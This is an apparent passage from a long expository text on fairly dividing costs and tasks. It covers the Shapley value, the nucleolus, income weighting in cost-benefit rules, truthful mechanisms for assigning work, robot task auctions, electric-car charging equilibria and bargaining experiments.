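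The Shapley value always gives exactly one division. It charges each party the cost that party adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join. West adds 6.5 if it joins first, 6.1 if it joins second, after Middle, 6.5 if it joins second, after East, and 5.3 if it joins last. It comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its average is (2 × 6.5 + 6.1 + 6.5 + 2 × 5.3)/6 = 6.03. Middle pays 3.53 and East pays 1.03, and this division is in the core.

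The Shapley value also gives A and B $30 each if each, acting alone, would have to get all three tasks done at a cost of $100. A adds $100 to the total cost if it joins first. If it joins second, it lowers the total from $100 to $60, a change of −$40. The average of the two is $30.

The division of costs depends on who counts as a party. In another of Young's examples, a lecturer's tour of New York, Boston and Chicago costs $540. Separate trips would cost $120, $180 and $420. A trip to New York and Boston would cost $180, one to Boston and Chicago $510, and one to New York and Chicago $480. If the three sponsors are the parties, the Shapley value charges them $60, $105 and $375. If we instead count each lecture as a party, and the lecturer gives two in New York, three in Boston and one in Chicago, the cities pay $52, $123 and $365.

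### The Swedish water study

Young and colleagues then compared seven methods on a real case from Skåne, in southern Sweden, where 18 municipalities needed more water. Costing every possible group of municipalities would have taken 262,143 estimates, so they merged the 18 into six units, based on geography and existing pipes. They designed a system to meet the demand forecast for 1980 and estimated what it would cost each combination of units to supply itself. The total was 83.82 million kronor if all six worked together and 108.61 million if each worked alone. The table shows three of the methods, with each unit under the name of its main town.

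| Unit | Cost alone | By population | Shapley value | Proportional nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ängelholm | 21.95 | 10.13 | 20.01 | 20.36 |
| Helsingborg | 17.08 | 21.00 | 10.71 | 12.46 |
| Kävlinge | 10.91 | 3.19 | 6.61 | 3.52 |
| Lund | 15.88 | 8.22 | 10.37 | 8.67 |
| Malmö | 20.81 | 34.22 | 16.94 | 18.82 |
| Trelleborg | 21.98 | 7.07 | 19.18 | 19.99 |

Dividing the cost by population charges Malmö 13 million more than it would pay alone, because population doesn't reflect the cheap source of water Malmö already has. The Shapley value charges no unit more than it would pay alone, but it charges Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund 27.69 million together, and the three could supply themselves for 27.26 million. The method most used for reservoirs charges each user the extra cost of including it, then divides the rest of the cost in proportion to each user's remaining benefit. Under this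 method, the same three units would pay even more, 29.80 million.

The nucleolus avoids this problem. It makes the smallest saving that any group gets from staying in, compared with acting alone, as large as possible, and it is in the core whenever the core is not empty. But a party's share can fall when the total cost rises. When Young and colleagues added an overrun of 4 million to the total bill, Kävlinge's share under the nucleolus fell from 5.00 to 4.51 million. The proportional version, which measures each group's advantage relative to the savings it could make without the others, doesn't have this fault. It divides an overrun in proportion to what each party saves by taking part, and Young and colleagues thought it deserved serious consideration.

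In practice, the municipalities divided their costs by population. The more sophisticated methods need a cost estimate for each of 63 combinations of units, and demand forecasts were uncertain, whereas census figures are hard to dispute. Young and colleagues found this choice unsurprising, although it fails their most basic test.

Dividing a joint bill in this way assumes that a krona is worth the same to everyone who pays. The stand-alone test does not need this assumption, because each town only compares two bills of its own. But we need the assumption to say that two towns gain equally when each saves a million kronor, or that equal shares of an overrun are equal burdens. It may be close enough to the truth for neighbouring municipalities, but it can be badly wrong for people with very different incomes.

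### Equal dollars and unequal burdens

Suppose A is poorer and needs money more. For the same hardship as before, it would now accept $12 for x, $6 for y and $2 for z, while B's prices stay the same. A now asks less than B for every task, so A does all three at a stated cost of $20. B pays A $10, and the two again bear equal burdens when measured in money.

| | A asks $60, $30, $10 | A asks $12, $6, $2 |
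|---|---|---|
| A does | y, z | x, y, z |
| A works | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| B pays A | $10 | $10 |
| Each bears, in dollars | $30 | $10 |
| A bears, in its own hours | 3 | 5 |

The last row divides A's net cost by the price A puts on an hour, which falls from $10 to $2. Even after we count how much more the $10 means to a poorer A, A's burden has grown by two thirds, while B's has fallen by two thirds. A would be better off doing y and z without payment, at a cost of $8.

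A's prices have all fallen by a factor of five, as they would under a change of units. The method cannot distinguish a party that finds the tasks easy from one that needs the money. If A had become five times faster, giving it more of the work would make sense.

One remedy is to agree on an assignment before anybody mentions money. If A does y and z and B does x, A bears a cost of $8 and B a cost of $20. B could then offer to pay A to do x as well. A would accept anything above $12, and B would pay up to $20. At $16, each gains $4. A still does all the work, but only on terms it prefers to doing 4 hours unpaid. As in Nash's solution, the result depends on the benchmark, which here is the agreed assignment, so a benchmark that is unfair to A would also produce an unfair price.

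Another way is to use a currency that nobody can buy, such as karma.

### Weighting money by income

Governments face the same problem when a rule costs some people money and benefits others. Cost-benefit analysis commonly adds up what everyone would pay for a change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains that tests of this kind tend to favour the rich, who can offer more. The usual correction multiplies each group's dollars by a weight that falls as income rises. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies assess their rules, recommended the formula

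wᵢ = (yᵢ / y_med)^(−ε),

where yᵢ is now the median income of group i, y_med is the median income of the whole country, and ε measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income grows.

If B earns the median and A earns a fifth of it, setting ε to 1 gives A a weight of 5. A's prices again count as $60, $30 and $10, and the lowest weighted total comes from giving y and z to A and x to B. This assignment has the lowest total for every ε between about 0.32 and 1.3. At 1.5, A's weight is about 11, and A does only z.

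The weights can determine who does the work, but if B can pay, it is better to use them to set the payment. Suppose A does y and z, B does x, and B pays A $3.33. Both then have a weighted burden of $23.33. If A instead does everything and B pays $16.67, A's net cost is $3.33, which counts as $16.67, and B's cost is also $16.67. Both are better off. Some economists would therefore leave weights out of individual decisions and correct inequality through taxes and benefits. This is a good argument if someone actually makes the payments, but otherwise using unweighted dollars leaves A with more work.

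In the United States, OMB added weights to Circular A-4, its guide for regulations, and Circular A-94, its guide for public programmes, in November 2023. Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the weights remained after public comment on the draft. The first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, appeared soon afterwards, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025). Its author worked on that analysis at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024. The Trump administration withdrew the revised A-4 in January 2025. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the revised A-94 that April and restored the 1992 version.

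In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (November 2026), Speck quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that the required analysis gives little useful guidance on tax and benefit rules because it ignores the rules' distributional goals.

Britain has moved in the other direction. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its guide to appraising public proposals, lets analysts leave payments between groups out of the cost-benefit total, where they cancel out, but requires a separate distributional analysis to show who ends up better or worse off. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* reports that the new edition more strongly encourages analysts to use weights where they are relevant.

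Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function*, objects that the 2023 weights turned a test of efficiency into a tool for redistribution. That is fair, but counting every dollar equally is also a judgment about how much a poor person's dollar matters. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, would base the main estimate on ordinary market values and show the effects on different groups beside it, so that decision-makers can weigh those effects themselves. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, discuss problems with the models and data that weights require.

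Income is also only a rough guide to hardship. If the two workers with the boxes earn the same wage, a weight based on income would not reflect one worker's bad back.

### Imposing a task on parties that hide their costs

So far we have assumed that the parties state their true prices. In the first example, A could claim that y costs it $49 instead of $30. A would still do y and z, but the stated total would rise to $79, each party's share would be $39.50, and B would pay A $19.50 instead of $10.

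*Fair imposition* (Porter, Shoham and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an organiser who can impose tasks and payments on the parties but doesn't know their costs. The motivating case was the US military, which moves much of its cargo and personnel on civilian aircraft. It could commandeer the planes, but not as a lasting policy. In another example, a company must cancel the upgrade of one of its three factories, and only each factory's manager knows how much the upgrade would raise that factory's output.

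Suppose a task must go to one of n parties, whose costs are v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ vₙ. A party's net burden is the cost of any work it does, plus what it pays, minus what it receives. A method is k-fair if no party's net burden is more than vₖ/n. If three parties have costs of 10, 16 and 30, the limit is 3.33 for 1-fairness, 5.33 for 2-fairness and 10 for 3-fairness.

1-fairness would be easy to achieve if the organiser knew the costs. The cheapest party would do the task and each of the others would pay it 3.33, so all three would bear 3.33. But if the organiser has to ask the parties for their costs, the cheapest party gains by claiming a cost just below 16. Porter and colleagues therefore require the method to be truthful, meaning that no party can gain by misstating its cost, whatever the others report. They also require no deficit, meaning that the organiser never pays out more than it collects.

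Porter and colleagues prove that no method is truthful, 2-fair and free of deficits. They first show that we can assume the party with the lowest cost does the task. If another party did it, we could move the task to the lowest-cost party and adjust both parties' payments to keep their burdens the same, and the organiser would lose nothing.

In a truthful method, a party's stated cost can affect its payment only by changing who does the task. Otherwise the party would state whichever cost brought the better payment. So the cheapest party must receive the same amount for any stated cost below 16. If its true cost were just under 16, it could bear at most 5.33 under 2-fairness, so that amount must be at least 10.67.

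Each of the other two must likewise pay the same amount whatever cost above 10 it states. If its true cost were just over 10, that would be the second-lowest cost, and under 2-fairness it would pay at most about 3.33. The organiser therefore collects at most 6.67 and pays out at least 10.67. The same argument shows that the organiser runs a deficit with any number of parties whenever the two lowest costs differ.

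Porter and colleagues found a method that achieves 3-fairness for three or more parties. The party that states the lowest cost does the task and receives the second-lowest stated cost. Each of the n parties, including that one, pays 1/n of the second-lowest cost that the others state.

| Party's cost | Receives | Pays | Net burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 30/3 = 10 | 10 + 10 − 16 = 4 |
| 16 | 0 | 30/3 = 10 | 10 |
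| 30 | 0 | 16/3 = 5.33 | 5.33 |

A party's stated cost affects only whether it gets the task. If the second party claimed a cost of 9 to win the task, it would receive 10 for work that costs it 16, and its burden would rise from 10 to 16. If the first party claimed 17 to avoid the task, it would pay 10 and lose its profit of 6.

No party's burden exceeds 10, but the party with the second-lowest cost pays almost twice as much as the party with the highest cost, and neither does any work. Porter and colleagues call this a competence penalty. They prove that every truthful method that never runs a deficit sometimes imposes such a penalty, even if it only has to keep each party's burden to at most 1/n of the highest cost.

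The same example shows why. The third party must pay the same amount whatever cost above 10 it states. If its cost were just over 10, the highest cost would be 16, so it can pay at most 5.33, a third of that. Without a competence penalty, the second party pays no more than the third, and so at most a third of its own cost. But the second party's charge can't depend on what it states either. If its cost were just over 10, the limit would be about 3.33, so it can pay at most that. The organiser therefore collects at most 8.67, less than the 10.67 it must pay the cheapest party.

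The 3-fair method also collects more than it pays out. The three burdens add up to 19.33 for a task that costs 10, and the organiser keeps the other 9.33. Porter and colleagues expect airlines would object if a government got its flight for free and also made a profit.

If the organiser is willing to contribute, everybody can pay 1/n of the *lowest* cost that the others state. The cheapest party then gains 0.67, the other two pay 3.33 each, and the organiser pays 4. This method is truthful, 1-fair and free of any competence penalty. Its deficit never exceeds the gap between the two lowest costs, so if two airlines could fly a route for $750,000 and $800,000, the government would pay at most $50,000.

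The cost of doing several tasks may differ from the sum of their separate costs. An airline, for example, may fly two routes for less than that sum if the second starts where the first ends. Porter and colleagues extend both methods to such cases by charging each party for its effect on the others' costs. The limit on burdens is then weaker, because it is the sum of the limits for the separate tasks and ignores any savings from combining them.

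For A and B, with their original prices, the truthful 1-fair method gives y and z to A and x to B. A receives $30 and B receives $10, so each bears a net cost of $10 and the organiser pays $40. That is a lot to pay for truthful reports when the whole job costs $60. The same difficulty arises in sharing a joint bill. In Young's book, Theodore Groves proves that no method can divide the full cost of a shared service among a firm's divisions, provide the best amount of it, and also get the divisions to report their true demand.

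Truthful prices don't solve the problem of the poorer A. In the example with three parties, the party that asks for 10 might be the most skilled or just the poorest, but the organiser would give it the task either way. So a party might bear the competence penalty because it is poor.

### Subsidies that even out the burdens

An organiser with money to spend can also make any assignment equitable. *Achieving Equitability with Subsidy* (Wang and Wei, 2025) shows that the cheapest way is to pay each party the difference between its own cost and the lowest cost any party bears. With the original prices, A does $40 of work and B does $20, so the organiser pays A $20 and each bears a net cost of $20. If A and B fund the payment themselves at $10 each, the result is the same as B paying A $10.

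The size of the subsidy depends on the assignment. Wang and Wei's method repeatedly gives the party with the lowest burden so far the remaining task that costs it least. In our example, y and z go to A and x goes to B, whichever party starts. The total subsidy is never more than n − 1 times the highest cost that any party puts on a single task. No method can guarantee a smaller total. If four people share three tasks that cost everyone $10 each, somebody will always be idle, and the organiser must pay the others $30 in total to compensate them, however the tasks are divided. Finding the smallest possible subsidy is NP-hard in general, because it includes deciding whether the parties can divide the work equally without one.

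Wang and Wei prove that one set of payments can make an assignment both equitable and envy-free exactly when each bundle costs the party that does it no more than it would cost anyone else. Suppose A's bundle costs A $40 and would cost B $80, and B's bundle costs B $20 and would cost A $60. Paying A $20 then achieves both.

Requiring an assignment to be both equitable and envy-free can cost the organiser much more. If one party is slightly cheaper than the others at every task, it must do all the work, and the organiser must pay for all of it. When A is poor, for example, it asks less than B for every task. Payments can then meet both conditions only if A works for 10 hours and receives $20 while B does nothing, which leaves both with a burden of zero.

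## Collecting costs and assigning tasks without a central planner

Most of the rules so far rely on the parties to state their costs, and a party can often get out of work by misstating them. If an hour counts the same as a point, the total-cost rule gives A all three tasks. But if A multiplies its hours by ten and reports 60, 30 and 10, B's reported cost for x is lower than A's, so B gets x and A works 4 hours instead of 10. B can then inflate its own figures, and the work goes to whoever exaggerates less.

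Normalising stops this, but A can still misreport how its costs compare across tasks. Under the equal-share rule for tasks that can be split, both parties bear 32.5% of their own total cost if they are honest, and A works 3.25 hours. Suppose A reports 4, 4.5 and 1.5 hours for x, y and z instead of 6, 3 and 1. The rule now gives A all of z and 11/19 of y, and both parties appear to bear 41%. A actually works only 1 + 3 × 11/19 = 2.74 hours, while B's cost rises from 32.5 points to 41.

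Since only proportions count, this report is equivalent to 2⅔, 3 and 1 hours. A has told the truth about y and z and understated x, a task it never does, so nobody will time A doing it. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show more generally that, under the equal-share rule for tasks, a party benefits from inflating the costs of the tasks it does and deflating the costs of those it doesn't, as long as the lie does not change who works on what.

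If A claims that x takes less than 1.2 hours, then under the rule A should do x before y, and A ends up working more than 7 hours. The 1.2-hour limit depends on B's figures, so A can lie safely only if it has some idea of them.

Competitive division is harder to exploit, because small changes to the cost of a task that a party doesn't do leave the division unchanged. Larger changes can still matter. If A and B have agreed to take the middle competitive division, A can cut its work by reporting 3.9 hours for x, because that leaves only the division in which A works least. A party can also misstate the costs of tasks it does, but whether it should raise or lower them depends on everybody's figures.

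### Why an efficient rule invites lying

Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that no rule without payments can be efficient, keep parties from gaining by lying about their costs, and meet even the basic requirement of giving equal burdens to parties that report the same costs. This holds even when costs are additive.

Suppose two workers divide sweeping and scrubbing, and can split either task. Both report a cost of 1 for sweeping. The first reports a cost of 4 for scrubbing and the second reports 2. Assume the rule for dividing the tasks is efficient, treats workers with equal reports equally, and never rewards lying.

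If the first worker had also reported 2 for scrubbing, each would bear half of the total cost of 3, or 1.5. If the first worker reports slightly more than 2, efficiency requires it to do all the sweeping before it does any scrubbing. Sweeping alone would cost only 1, so a worker whose true cost for scrubbing was 2 would gain by reporting slightly more. To prevent this, the rule must also give the first worker a quarter of the scrubbing, which brings that worker's cost back to 1.5. The share must be the same quarter for every report above 2, including 4, or workers would choose whichever report brought the smallest share. The second worker therefore does three quarters of the scrubbing.

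Suppose the second worker claims that scrubbing costs it 3. By the same reasoning, equal reports would give each worker half of the total cost of 4, so the first worker does the sweeping and a third of the scrubbing. The second worker does the other two thirds, which is less than the three quarters it would do if it told the truth. It gains by lying, so the rule we assumed cannot exist.

A rule can be immune to lying if it gives up efficiency, for example by splitting every task equally whatever anybody reports. If A puts the two tasks at 1% and 99% of its total and B puts them at 99% and 1%, each could do its easy task for a combined cost of 2%, but an equal split gives a combined cost of 100%. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?*, prove that under every truthful rule for two parties and splittable tasks, the combined cost on this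 normalised scale can be any number of times the lowest possible.

For whole tasks and two parties, Li and colleagues turn truthful rules for goods, meaning things people want, into truthful rules for tasks. They run a goods rule with the parties' costs in place of values, then swap the two bundles. For example, one rule for three goods lets A pick its favourite and gives B the other two. After the swap, B does the task A minds most and A does the other two. In our example, B does x and A does y and z, the same assignment that many other rules produced.

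A cannot gain by lying under this rule, and A is the only party that reports anything. Both parties also stay within their maximin shares. But the rule ignores B's costs, so B would have to do x even if x accounted for 90 of B's 100 points.

Li and colleagues show that a truthful rule can always give two parties an assignment that is envy-free up to one task when there are at most four tasks, but not when there are more. The best truthful rule for ten tasks can leave a party with a cost of up to 1.8 times its maximin share, a factor that approaches 2 as the number of tasks grows. *Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms with Best of Both Worlds Fairness and Efficiency* (2024) proves that, even with two parties and four tasks that each party either minds or doesn't, no truthful rule without lotteries is always both Pareto-optimal and equitable up to one task.

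Lotteries do better because they can remove any reason to lie. If each of n parties has a 1/n chance of getting each task, a party's expected cost is 1/n of its total cost for all the tasks, whatever it reports. But drawing lots separately for each task could give every task to one party. *Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports only to prevent this. Its simplest method ranks the tasks from most to least costly for each party, cuts each ranking into blocks of n, and arranges the lottery so that no party gets two tasks from the same block of its own ranking.

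A's blocks are x and y, followed by z. B's are y and z, followed by x. If each party must have an even chance of each task, the lottery has to be a coin toss between two assignments. Either A does x and z and B does y, or A does y and B does x and z. The expected costs are 5 hours for A and 50 points for B. Both would be better off if A did y and z and B did x, because their costs would then be 4 hours and 20 points.

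More elaborate versions keep each party's cost within 1.97 times its maximin share in every possible draw, for any number of parties. For two parties the factor is 4/3, and Lin and colleagues prove that no truthful lottery can achieve a lower factor. These methods compare a party's costs only with each other, so they need no exchange rate between parties.

### Paying machines to tell the truth

Payments can give parties a reason to report their costs honestly. In Porter and colleagues' method, the lowest bidder does the task and is paid the second-lowest bid. Auctioning every task this way minimises the total cost, but it may assign all the work to one party.

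*Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) gives an example, restated here in minutes, in which ten machines must process ten jobs. Each job takes the first machine 60 minutes and any other machine 61. The first machine wins every auction and works for 600 minutes, although giving each machine one job would finish everything in 61. With n machines, the auction never takes more than n times the best possible time, because it minimises the total working time, and in the best schedule that total is at most n times the working time of the busiest machine.

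In 1999 Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen conjectured that no truthful rule without lotteries could guarantee a better factor than n. By 2020 researchers had ruled out only factors below about 3, according to Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. Their result holds even if the planner has unlimited computing power, so the limit comes from the need for honest reports.

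The proof uses one central machine and n − 1 others. For each job, only the central machine and one of the others are fast enough to be worth considering. Christodoulou and colleagues show that, for any truthful rule, there are processing times for which the rule gives all these jobs to the central machine, even though that machine needs about n − 1 times as long to do them all as any other machine would need for its own job. Adding one more job that only the central machine can do raises the factor to n.

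Using lotteries roughly halves the best factor the planner can guarantee. In November 2026, Li, and independently Wang and colleagues, proved that no truthful lottery can guarantee a factor below (n + 1)/2 for n machines. Li also found a lottery that achieves this factor for seven or more machines. With ten machines, lotteries lower the best factor from 10 to 5.5.

A similar arrangement shows where this number comes from. Suppose the central machine has an hour-long job of its own, and there are n − 1 shared jobs, each of which it or one other machine can do in an hour. A rule that treats machines alike and considers each shared job separately gives each machine a half chance of getting it. The best schedule would give every shared job to the other machine, but finding it requires looking at all the jobs together. Li proves that truthfulness in effect stops the rule from using that information.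 The central machine's expected work is therefore 1 hour for its own job plus half an hour for each shared job, or (n + 1)/2 hours in total.

These results assume that working times can be compared across machines and that a minute of work is worth one unit of money to every owner, who wants to maximise its payment minus its processing time. Suppose one owner needs $2 a minute, while the rule assumes $1. If a job takes its machine 10 minutes and the next fastest takes 15, the owner would receive $15 for work that costs it $20. It would rather claim that the job takes 16 minutes and lose the auction. Owners could bid in dollars, but then the planner would be balancing dollar costs instead of working times.

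The factor n also compares machines' working times directly. This makes sense if a customer is waiting for the last job to finish, because the customer doesn't care whose machine is late. It is less useful for judging fairness because it leaves out the payments. The machine that works 600 minutes receives 610 units of money, so its owner ends up better off than the nine whose machines do nothing. Porter and colleagues' limits on fair imposition, by contrast, apply to what each party bears after payments.

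### What the bids measure

Auctions also work without payments when the parties are machines built to cooperate. A robot announces a task, the others bid what it would cost them to do it, and the lowest bidder takes the task. Nobody has to collect all the costs in one place, but the designer has to decide what a bid measures.

Suppose a wheeled robot and a drone share deliveries. The drone is ten times as fast and uses ten times as much energy per metre. If they bid in seconds, the drone wins every delivery unless it has more than ten times as far to go. If they bid in energy, the wheeled robot wins unless it has more than ten times as far to go. If they bid in metres, the nearer one wins. Choosing the unit, which may look like a technical detail, therefore determines how the robots' costs are compared.

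The outcome also depends on whether a bid is the extra cost of the new task or the machine's total load including that task. With extra costs, the machine that takes 60 minutes per job wins all ten jobs. With total loads, it wins the first, but it would need 120 minutes for two, so the others outbid it at 61 and every machine gets one job. Bidding extra costs tends towards the total-cost rule, and bidding total loads tends towards the largest-burden rule. If the machines had selfish owners, an owner who wanted less work could overstate its machine's existing load when bidding total loads.

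*Fairness in Multi-Agent Planning* (Pozanco and Borrajo, 2022) shows how much the division of work depends on the objective, using an example in which a central planner assigns eight warehouse jobs to three robots. Each step takes a robot one unit of time and one of energy. The plan that uses the least energy, 9 units, has one robot do all eight jobs. The fastest plan finishes in 6 steps, using two robots and leaving the third idle. Making the number of jobs as even as possible gives the robots three, three and two jobs.

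Counting jobs treats every job as the same burden for every robot. Pozanco and Borrajo also consider balancing the cost of each robot's actions, which treats a unit of energy or time as equal for all robots. If balance were the only objective, a planner could equalize workloads by making idle robots drive in circles, so Pozanco and Borrajo include total cost in the objective too. Their reasons for spreading the work include wear on the robots and the risk that one breaks down, and neither reason assumes that a robot bears a burden. They also mention human employees, for whom the concern is burnout, which a count of jobs measures much more crudely than it measures wear on a robot.

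### Trucking firms and the price of evenness

The Rotterdam scheme of Ye and colleagues uses a daily auction in which each firm receives the price it asked for. The scheme evens out the number of jobs across firms because the planner doesn't know their true gains. Ye and colleagues worried that firms that never won would stop bidding.

They simulated 250 jobs and 50 firms, with 100 runs per scenario. When all firms drew their prices from the same €30 to €60 range, spreading the jobs evenly added at most 2.4% to the total payment. When half the firms asked for €30 to €50 and the other half for €40 to €60, it added up to 17.3%, because the planner had to move jobs from cheap firms to expensive ones. Spreading jobs evenly therefore costs most when firms' prices differ most, which is also when a job is least likely to be worth the same to all of them. A firm that asks for €50 because its costs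 are €49 gains much less from a job at that price than a firm whose costs are €30.

Because the planner counts jobs before it looks at prices, some firms gain bargaining power. In Ye and colleagues' example with five jobs and three companies, the first company can do only one job and asks 20 for it, while another company would do it for 10. But the most even split requires the first company to have a job, so it would win this one at any price. A planner who wants to keep this rule probably needs a price ceiling or a payment that does not depend on the firm's own bid.

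### Fairness to the tasks

Some recent work on robots measures fairness to the people or places the robots serve, and not to the robots. Liu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, study teams in which each robot takes one task and sees only what is near it. A task is well served if the robot's skills suit it and the robot doesn't have far to travel. Their method trains the robots to imitate a central assignment that maximises

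w₁ log u₁ + w₂ log u₂ + …,

where uⱼ is how well the assigned robot serves task j and wⱼ is the task's importance. With equal weights this is the same as maximising the product of the scores, as in Nash's solution with "no service" as the benchmark. Whatever the weights, rescaling one task's scores doesn't change the best assignment.

To judge the results, however, Liu and colleagues divide each task's service score by its importance and apply Jain's index to the ratios. The index is the square of their sum, divided by the number of tasks times the sum of their squares, and it equals 1 when all the ratios are equal. If two tasks both have a ratio of 1 and we double the scale for one of them, the index falls from 1 to 9/10, although the service has not changed. The fairness measure therefore depends on each task's units, even though the assignment does not. They also test a rule that minimises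 the longest distance any robot travels, which treats a metre as the same burden for every robot.

### When the parties choose for themselves

In some settings nobody assigns the work, and the parties choose for themselves. In *Fair Coordination in Strategic Scheduling*, Lee, Bullinger and colleagues (2025) consider people who each have a job to run and pick one of several identical machines. Everyone on a machine waits until all its jobs are done. A division of the jobs is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if nobody would wait less by moving alone to another machine.

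When four jobs of 5, 4, 4 and 1 hours are divided between two machines, only two divisions are stable. In one, the 5-hour and 1-hour jobs share a machine and finish after 6 hours, while the two 4-hour jobs share the other and finish after 8. Both owners of the 4-hour jobs would rather trade places with the owner of the 5-hour job, who waits less despite adding more work to the machine. In the other division, the 5-hour job shares a machine with one 4-hour job, and the 1-hour job shares with the other. One owner of a 4-hour job then waits 9 hours and the other waits 5, although their jobs are the same.

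Stability and envy-freeness need no common unit here, because each person compares only their own waiting times. Minimising the longest wait does require comparing different people's waits, as does Lee and colleagues' condition that equal jobs should wait equally long. Both treat an hour of waiting as the same for everyone.

Stability is an attractive requirement when no one can enforce an assignment, but more than one assignment may be stable, as the four jobs show. If the parties share a limited resource, there can be infinitely many stable assignments. This happens with the two identical electric cars that Hall and colleagues studied, where each driver wants to reach a target charge and pays an electricity price that rises with total demand.

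In this example, a driver's shadow price is how much their cost would fall with a little more charge, which is the most it would be worth paying for the extra capacity. It is proportional to 0.818 − s, where s is the car's share, so it falls in a straight line as the car gets more charge and reaches zero at a share of 0.818. Beyond that share, the electricity bill for more charge outweighs the benefit.

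A division of the full capacity is an equilibrium if neither driver's shadow price is negative. Neither driver can then take more, because nothing is left, and neither wants to take less. Every division that gives each driver between 0.182 and 0.818 of the capacity is an equilibrium. Multiplying the first driver's costs by any positive number doesn't change the share at which that driver's shadow price reaches zero, so the set of equilibria stays the same.

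The usual way to choose among them is to require equal shadow prices. For identical cars this gives 0.5 each. But if we triple the first driver's costs, the condition becomes

3 × (0.818 − s) = 0.818 − (1 − s),

and s is 0.659, which leaves 0.341 for the second car. If the first driver's costs were in minutes and the second's in hours, the factor would be 60 and the first car would get 0.81. Each driver can absorb a change of units in their own shadow price, but a price that both must share cannot absorb two different changes.

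Engineers often call the equal-price equilibrium fair, because everyone faces the same price. *Hierarchical Variational Inequality Problem for Noncooperative Game-Theoretic Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2025), for instance, lists fairness among its advantages, and looks for ways to choose among several such equilibria without a trusted central authority. Hall and colleagues reply that equal prices are fair only if the drivers' costs have a common unit. When each party's cost depends only on its own share, the equal-price equilibrium is also the one with the lowest total cost, so it makes the same comparison as the total-cost rule. (In the charging example the two can differ, because each car's demand raises the other's electricity price.)

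They also multiply the costs of three cars by 1, 2 and 3, and the equal-price equilibrium shifts charge towards the cars with larger factors. Such factors could arise if drivers care about how far they can drive and some cars use more energy per kilometre. The least efficient car would then get the most charge. Some people would accept this, since its driver needs more energy for the same trip, but others would see it as a reward for owning a wasteful car.

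### Choosing the equilibrium openly

Hall and colleagues propose choosing among the equilibria with a fairness measure that depends on whether the drivers' costs can be compared. If they can, the planner can minimise the total or the largest cost. If they cannot, the planner can maximise the product of the drivers' savings compared with not charging at all. Shilov and colleagues give engineers similar advice about choosing a rule.

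With two cars and one shared limit, this equilibrium can be found by searching along the line from 0.182 to 0.818. For larger groups that share a single limit, Hall and colleagues multiply each party's cost by a weight and find the equal-price equilibrium for those weights. Different weights lead to different equilibria, so they search for the weights whose equilibrium scores best. They use the weights only for this search, so nobody has to justify them as exchange rates between the parties' costs.

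Avoiding comparisons between the parties' costs can make the calculation harder. When costs are quadratic and there are several shared limits, the equilibrium with the lowest total cost can often be worked out in advance for every situation, as a set of simple formulas. Maximizing the product of savings or minimizing the largest burden may require a new search each time.

The product rule also removes one incentive to lie, because a driver who reports costs three times as high gets no extra capacity. But in this model a driver can still get more charge by claiming to need a fuller battery, because that changes the shape of the cost function and not just its unit. The operator can limit such false claims, for example by reading the car's battery level directly, but the driver's plans for the next day are much harder to check.

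## Checking whether the parties accept the result

A may accept that y and z together take it less time than x and still object that it does two tasks while B does one. Economists have studied such reactions for decades, in laboratories and with questionnaires. Most of their experiments use things people want, such as money or fruit, so applying the results to tasks requires some care.

### Bargaining with and without the other side's prize

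Nash's solution does not depend on the units of either party's scale, so if it describes how people bargain, rescaling one person's payoffs should not change who gets what. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews a 1975 experiment in which Nydegger and Owen tested this. Ten pairs of students divided a dollar face to face, and all ten split it evenly. Ten other pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. Nash's solution gives each player 30 chips, but all ten pairs gave 40 to the player who earned 1 cent per chip and 20 to the other, so that both earned 40 cents.

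This test assumes that a player who wins twice as much money is twice as well off. Roth and Malouf avoided the assumption in 1979 by having pairs bargain over lottery tickets. Each player had their own prize, and a player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning it. If we set the value of winning at 1 and of losing at 0, an agreement is worth the player's chance of winning. A bigger prize only changes the unit of value, so Nash's solution gives each player half the tickets whatever the prizes are.

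The players sat at separate computer terminals and typed messages to opponents they could not identify. In two of the four games, both prizes were $1. In the other two, the first player's prize was $1.25 and the second player's was $3.75, so the first player needed 75% of the tickets for their expected winnings to be equal. Eleven pairs knew both prizes, and in eight pairs each player knew only their own. The table gives the first player's average lead, in percentage points of the tickets.

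| Prizes | Most the second player could get | Lead when both knew both prizes | Lead when each knew only their own | Lead that equalises expected money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 | 0 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 | 50 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 | 50 |

Under Nash's theory, learning the other player's prize should not matter, but learning it moved the agreements 69% of the way to equal expected money in one game and 43% in another. Secrecy also favoured the player with the $3.75 prize in the third game. If the pairs gave out all the tickets, that player could expect about $1.92 when the prizes were secret and $1.23 when both players knew them.

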